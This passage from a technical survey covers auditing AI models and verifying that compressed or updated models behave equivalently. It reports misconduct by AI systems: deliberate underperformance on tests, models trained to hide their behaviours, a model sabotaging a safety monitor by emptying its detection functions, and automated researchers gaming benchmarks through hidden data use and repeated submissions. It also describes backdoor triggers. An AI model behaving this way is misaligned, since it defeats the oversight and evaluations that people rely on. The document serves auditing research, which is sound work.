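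Hidden behaviors in a model are hard to find. Kocher and colleagues summarize two contests. In one, teams looked for 52 hidden biases, and not all of them succeeded even after tens of hours of work. In the other, auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than the three they would have gotten right by calling every model honest.

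In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a set of models that won't confess to their hidden behaviors, and an AI agent to investigate them. The agent's most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. As with the weight-based diffing method described earlier, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing harder still. The success rate on one set of test models therefore poorly predicts the rate on another.

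The same caution applies to an exercise in which auditors at Anthropic caught a model that had committed overt sabotage. When asked to repair a crashing AI safety monitor, the model made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. Anthropic notes that subtler sabotage would be a harder test. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* adds that such audits need people to read the transcripts, because automated agents alone miss subtle sabotage.

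### Composing the probe set

An audit needs several kinds of probes because each kind can miss what another finds. For the repair chain's model, the set might look like this:

| Part | Example | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task inputs | Whether it is safe to drive with squealing brakes | Poor work on the task | Changes anywhere else |
| Near neighbors | A question about boats, or about money in the chain's message template | Changes tied to the subject or form of the training data | Cues the auditor overlooked, and wider faults if the developer trained on similar cases |
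| Unrelated inputs | Requests for medical or personal advice | Broad changes such as emergent misalignment | Changes that need a cue |
| Realistic inputs | Messages from the chain's own customers | How often users will meet a change | Rare changes |
| Varied conditions | The same questions in Spanish, with next year's date, or with tools available | Behavior that depends on language, date or format | A secret trigger |
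| Searched inputs | Prompts that another model writes to provoke failures | Rare failures | How common a failure is |

The auditor should report results for cued and uncued probes separately, because a pooled rate would depend mainly on how many of each the set contained. If 22% of answers to cued probes are misaligned and no answers to uncued probes are, the pooled rate is 11% when half the probes are cued and about 2% when one-tenth are.

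Unrelated prompts must give the behavior a chance to appear. Few prompts did so for the gender assumption that Kempf and colleagues missed. An auditor with white-box access may be able to choose better prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The auditor could then sample more answers to the questions most likely to produce misaligned ones.

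The format of the probes deserves as much attention as their subject. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the models misbehaved when they acted as agents, and an audit made up of chat questions would probably have missed that misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

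Running 1,000 questions under all 30 combinations of five languages, three formats and two dates would take 30,000 probes. The auditor can instead assign one combination to each question at random. About 200 questions will then be in Spanish, and if none of them produces a new harmful answer, the rate in Spanish is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But if a change appears only when Spanish, a tool and next year's date are combined, only about 33 probes will test for it. If none of those produces a new harmful answer, the rate for that combination is below about 9% with the same confidence. An auditor who has a reason to suspect that combination should test it separately.

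### Keeping probes secret and fresh

Auditors have to keep part of the probe set hidden from the developer. The automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes built training data to imitate the benchmark that would score them, or secretly used the benchmark's data. Some also resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten submissions will on average be about three points too high. Scoring the final version on fresh samples removes that advantage.

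Even an honest developer makes probes less informative by training on cases similar to a failure the auditor reported. A better result on the old probes is then no longer good evidence of how the model behaves on other inputs. After each repair, the auditor should draw new probes from the same sources and run them on both the original and the repaired model, so that the comparison doesn't depend on saved outputs. Keeping some probes fixed and public is still useful for tracking a model across releases and for letting others repeat the audit.

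Published probes also end up in later training data. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before the blackmail scenario was published, so that the pretraining data could not have included it.

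## Claims that an updated or compressed model is equivalent

Developers expect fine-tuning to change a model, but when they compress a model or move it to faster software, they usually tell customers that nothing important has changed. The evidence for such claims ranges from a few benchmark scores to mathematical proofs, but so far the proofs cover only very small networks or very narrow claims.

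### Benchmark scores and added loss

Developers of compressed models mostly cite perplexity and accuracy on well-known benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, where the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Developers often report accuracy as a "recovery" rate, which is the compressed model's average score as a percentage of the original's.

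Both numbers are averages, so they can stay the same while many individual answers change. They also come from a sample, and the average over all text may be worse. A safety test of the original model doesn't guarantee that the compressed model is safe, since a model can be benign at full precision and harmful after compression.

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, put a bound on the loss that compression adds. They count only the tokens on which the copy does worse than the reference, so gains elsewhere can't cancel the damage. They cap the loss on each token at 10 and divide by 10, which gives every passage of text a damage score between 0 and 1. Let $\hat d$ be the average damage on $m$ random passages and $D$ the average over the whole collection. With confidence $1-\delta$, $D$ is at most the largest value that satisfies

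$$\hat d \ln\frac{\hat d}{D} + (1-\hat d)\ln\frac{1-\hat d}{1-D} \le \frac{C + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The term $C$ accounts for choosing the copy after looking at the data. It depends on a prior, a set of probabilities that the tester assigns to the possible copies before drawing the passages. If the prior gives each of $N$ copies the same probability, $C = \ln N$. When the measured damage is zero, the result is essentially the earlier bound for a vendor who picks one of several candidates.

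The researchers applied this to GPT-2 by compressing three of its twelve feed-forward blocks so that each weight took only two or three values. They settled on six versions before drawing 4,096 passages of Wikipedia text. For the best version, the certificate bounds the added loss at 0.46 per token. The added loss measured on 1,024 further passages was 0.36, so the bound is fairly tight. But the copy's net loss rose by 0.25, raising perplexity by about 29%. Few people would call this copy equivalent to GPT-2, even though the certificate is valid.

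The penalty becomes a problem when the prior has to cover every possible setting of the weights. Eamaz and Soltanalian reduce it by pooling all versions that have the same loss on every input. If two of three equally likely versions behave alike, specifying their shared behavior instead of one exact version lowers the penalty from $\ln 3$ to $\ln(3/2)$, a reduction of one bit. In GPT-2's last feed-forward block, pooling reduced the penalty by about 15 bits out of several million, and the resulting bound on the error rate was 100%.

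For whole models, the method gave useful bounds only on networks with about 10,000 weights. Six of these, trained on Shakespeare, had a measured loss of 3.3 to 3.6 bits per character. The certificates put upper bounds of 5.0 to 5.4 on that loss, compared with 6.0 for guessing at random among the 65 characters. They do not bound a model's distance from a reference.

In another experiment, the researchers tried 256 combinations of number formats on each of three small models. They kept the combinations that gave the same four-token continuation as the original model on all of 256 probes, which left between 18 and 29 for each model. On 1.2% to 1.6% of 8,192 fresh probes, at least one of the remaining combinations differed from the original, so all three groups exceeded the 1% limit that the researchers had set in advance.

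A certificate's reference model can also differ from the one a reader would expect. In OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, Eamaz and Soltanalian found 27,550 last-layer weights whose signs can be flipped in any combination. When the model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens (its cache) in 8 bits, with high confidence at most 0.22% of passages have a prediction that some combination of flips would change. This bound compares the model before and after the flips, with an 8-bit cache in both cases. It doesn't cover the switch from a 16-bit to an 8-bit cache, which itself changed about 2.2% of predictions.

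### Proof over a whole region

A tester can use formal verification instead of probes to try to prove that two networks agree throughout a region of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most 1% in each pixel. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) try to prove either $\varepsilon$-equivalence, which requires the outputs to differ by less than $\varepsilon$ throughout the region, or argmax equivalence, which they call top-1 equivalence.

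One could compute the range of each network's outputs separately and compare the ranges, but this gives very poor bounds. Better tools follow the difference between the networks from layer to layer. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, write the difference after the weighted sums of layer $k$ as

$$\delta_k = (W_k - W'_k)\,x_{k-1} + W'_k\,\hat\delta_{k-1} + (b_k - b'_k),$$

where $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the reference's weights and biases, $W'_k$ and $b'_k$ are the candidate's, $x_{k-1}$ is the reference's output from the layer before, and $\hat\delta_{k-1}$ is the difference between the two networks' outputs from that layer. The first and last terms are the new difference that this layer adds, and the middle term carries forward the old one. A ReLU can shrink a difference but never enlarge it.

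Suppose the reference computes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, the compressed copy computes $3.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.9x)$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The outputs range from 0 to 6 and from 0 to 5.89, so the ranges alone would allow a difference of 6. Before the ReLU, however, the difference is $0.1x$, which is at most 0.1 in size, and it is still at most 0.1 afterward. The reference's neuron outputs something between 0 and 2. The final difference therefore lies in

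$$-0.1 \times [0, 2] + 3.1 \times [-0.1, 0.1] = [-0.51,\ 0.31].$$

This proves that the networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.51 on the interval. The true maximum difference is 0.11, so the bound is valid but loose.

A tool can tighten the bound by splitting the region. When $x$ is negative, both neurons are off and the outputs are identical. When $x$ is positive, both networks are linear, and a tool that keeps its bounds as formulas in $x$ finds that the difference is exactly $0.11x$. One split is enough here, but a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ on/off combinations.

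For ReLU networks, no method is likely to avoid this growth in every case. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* proves that deciding $\varepsilon$-equivalence is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues prove the same for top-1 equivalence. Checking whether two networks differ on a given input is quick, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every pair of networks whether there is an input on which they differ.

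Proving equivalence can still be feasible in particular cases. Teuber and colleagues tested their tool, VeryDiff, on pruned copies of small networks. For ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it proved $\varepsilon$-equivalence in 150 cases and found a counterexample in 153. A leading general-purpose verifier proved it in 121 and found a counterexample in 150. On networks that read handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the general-purpose verifier.

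Following the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence. Wherever the reference's two highest scores are nearly tied, even a tiny difference can change which comes first, and a large region nearly always contains such inputs. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the same top output only where the reference gives it a probability of at least some $c$. In that case, its score leads every other score by at least

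$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

which is 2.2 for $c = 0.9$. If the tool can prove that compression never reduces the lead by that much, the top output can't change. This is the same reasoning as Felicio's margin rule, applied to a whole region at once. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 cases of this kind and the general-purpose verifier 18. For a few of those networks, the proof covered only inputs on which the reference was at least 99.99999% confident, and such a guarantee is nearly empty.

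Li and colleagues relax the requirement differently, by requiring the difference to be small on only a stated share of the region. To compare a pruned network with its original, they replace each missing neuron with a dummy that outputs zero. In one of their examples, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference is known to lie between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$. Their method certifies that the difference is at most 0.5 in size for 23.6% of inputs, compared with 13.9% for an older method. Direct calculation from the same bounds gives a share of at least 77.8%, because the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever $x$ is above about −0.56. The share is measured by volume, which may have little to do with the inputs users send.

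All these networks are tiny. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights, so a language model with 8 billion weights is about 600,000 times as large. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of comparing one network's outputs on two nearby inputs, and it still tests on ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

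### Checking every prompt

If the set of permitted prompts is small enough, a tester can simply try them all. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, did this to find out whether models would reveal a secret. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to memorize invented 16-character codes and to refuse to disclose them. Their prompts came from a template with four slots (a role, a request, an output form and some kind of pressure) and eight choices for each slot, which makes

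$$8^4 = 4{,}096$$

prompts. They ran every prompt on 48 combinations of a fine-tuned model and a secret, with greedy decoding. In 18 of them, no prompt revealed the secret. This result needs no confidence level because there was no sampling.

Sampling would have been much less reliable. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would, on average, have found no leaks in 41% of the 30 leaking combinations. Thirteen of those combinations leaked on seven or fewer prompts. If only one prompt in the set leaks, a tester has to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

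The guarantee covers only the prompts in the set and the conditions of the run. One combination passed all 4,096 prompts when Feng and Stiller ran them one at a time, and repeating that run in the same order produced identical outputs. But the combination leaked a secret on one of the prompts when the software processed them in groups of eight. An automated search that used other prompts also extracted that secret.

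The same approach can settle whether two models are equivalent in a product with restricted inputs. Suppose a pharmacy's software builds its prompts from a form with 500 medicines, 20 age groups and four questions. The form can produce 40,000 prompts, and a tester can run both models on all of them with greedy decoding to find out whether they ever disagree. This would certainly expose the warfarin service if warfarin is on the list. But adding a free-text field that accepts even one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 would raise the number of prompts to about five billion.

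In principle, a proof could cover a large set of prompts without testing each one. Feng and Stiller show that this can be done in polynomial time for a very restricted kind of attention model, in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens and a single attention head in the last layer attends to the whole prompt. The problem becomes coNP-complete with just two layers that each attend to the whole prompt, and commercial models have dozens of such layers.

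### The same weights in different software

A provider can prove that it is using the right weights without showing how the model behaves. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint, so customers who download a model can check their copy against a published hash. Customers of a remote service can't see the file, so the provider needs attestation, in which a processor with a built-in secret key signs a statement identifying the weights and software it has loaded.

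The customer then has to trust the maker of the processor. The attestation must also cover all the software between the request and the answer. Otherwise, the provider of the warfarin service could truthfully attest that a server holds the reference's weights while a program on another machine sends some requests elsewhere.

The same weights can produce different outputs even when the provider is honest. Eamaz and Soltanalian ran one GPT-2 file with several settings for its cache, which holds numbers known as keys and values. With 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, 95.8% of the model's token predictions were the same as with a 16-bit cache. With 4-bit keys and 8-bit values, which take up the same amount of memory, only 85.1% were the same. A hash of the weights is identical in all three cases.

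Programming errors are another cause. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares how two widely used programs, HuggingFace Transformers and vLLM, run the same model. Its tool starts by matching the inputs and weights, even where one program stores a table of weights with its rows and columns swapped. If two steps perform the same operation on matching inputs, their outputs must match. Where the programs use different operations but get matching numbers, the tool proposes a general rule and tries to confirm it. If it can link the final outputs in this way, it reports that the two versions are equivalent.

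The tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems, which the programs' developers confirmed. For some operations whose inner workings it can't analyze, it confirms a rule only by random tests, so its result is not always a proof. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) proposes a similar method for checking that a model split across several devices computes the same thing as it would on one device.

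Attestation and software checks can rule out hidden routing, which agreement on probes alone cannot. They do this by showing the customer that the candidate runs the reference's weights in checked software, with no other program in between. A modest probe set is then enough to look for ordinary mistakes in the settings.

### Similar models in rules and safety frameworks

Regulators also have to decide when a new model is similar enough to an old one to need fewer tests. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

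Companies that sign up to this chapter must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another one that already complies with the code. Whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on whether the two perform comparably on benchmarks. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies need not publish summaries of their safety framework and model report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

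The claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one is weaker than a claim of equivalence. It allows the new model to behave quite differently, including more safely, so the appropriate statistical test is one-sided, as in a non-inferiority trial in medicine. Suppose both models give harmful answers to 2% of a certain kind of request, and the tolerance is one percentage point. A tester needs about 2,400 requests per model to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model is not worse by more than that. Showing that it is neither worse nor better by more than a point requires about 3,400 per model.

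Comparable benchmark scores are good evidence of comparable abilities but weaker evidence of comparable safety. The models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and harmful data looked normal until a prompt contained the right cue. Benchmarks are therefore more convincing when a company has only rounded the weights using a published method than when it has trained the model on new data. Small losses in safety could also accumulate over successive versions, a problem known as biocreep, if a model that qualified as similarly safe can serve as the standard for the next one. A regulator can prevent this by only accepting reference models that outsiders have evaluated directly.

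Developers' safety frameworks need a similar rule for deciding when a new version requires new tests. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a template framework for developers that has a section on similarly safe or safer models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used the size of the change. It called for a full assessment when a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold since the last assessment, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

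A rule that requires a full assessment when an update uses enough compute applies however well the model behaves on tests. But it would miss small updates with large effects, such as the training on 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. A rule based on quick behavioral tests would catch some of these cases but miss any behavior that the tests don't elicit. Since the two rules fail in different situations, it makes sense to run the full assessment if either rule requires it.

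### A claim written badly and well

A company might announce:

> Our 4-bit model matches the original.

This names no inputs, comparison rule or tolerance. If the company uses the model to sort customers' requests into categories, it could write instead:

> We compared the 4-bit copy of our model (file hash 7c1e…, 8-bit cache) with the 16-bit original (file hash 92ab…, 16-bit cache). Both ran in the same version of vLLM on the same type of processor, with greedy decoding and our standard system prompt. After finishing the copy, we drew 5,000 requests at random from our English-language support traffic of October 2026, no more than one per conversation. Each model assigned every request to one of 12 categories. The copy chose a different category for 41 requests, so we are 95% confident that it disagrees with the original on less than 1.1% of such traffic, which is below the 2% limit we had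 set before the test. Restarting the original changed 6 of its answers. We did not test other languages, other tasks or requests that involve tools, and we cannot rule out a difference that depends on a rare or secret trigger.

Customers can use these details to work out how far the claim applies to them. If a tenth of a customer's requests are in Spanish and the rest are like the company's own, the bound rises to about 11%. If the customer then tests 300 randomly chosen Spanish requests and the models agree on all of them, the bound falls to about 1.1%, with slightly lower confidence.
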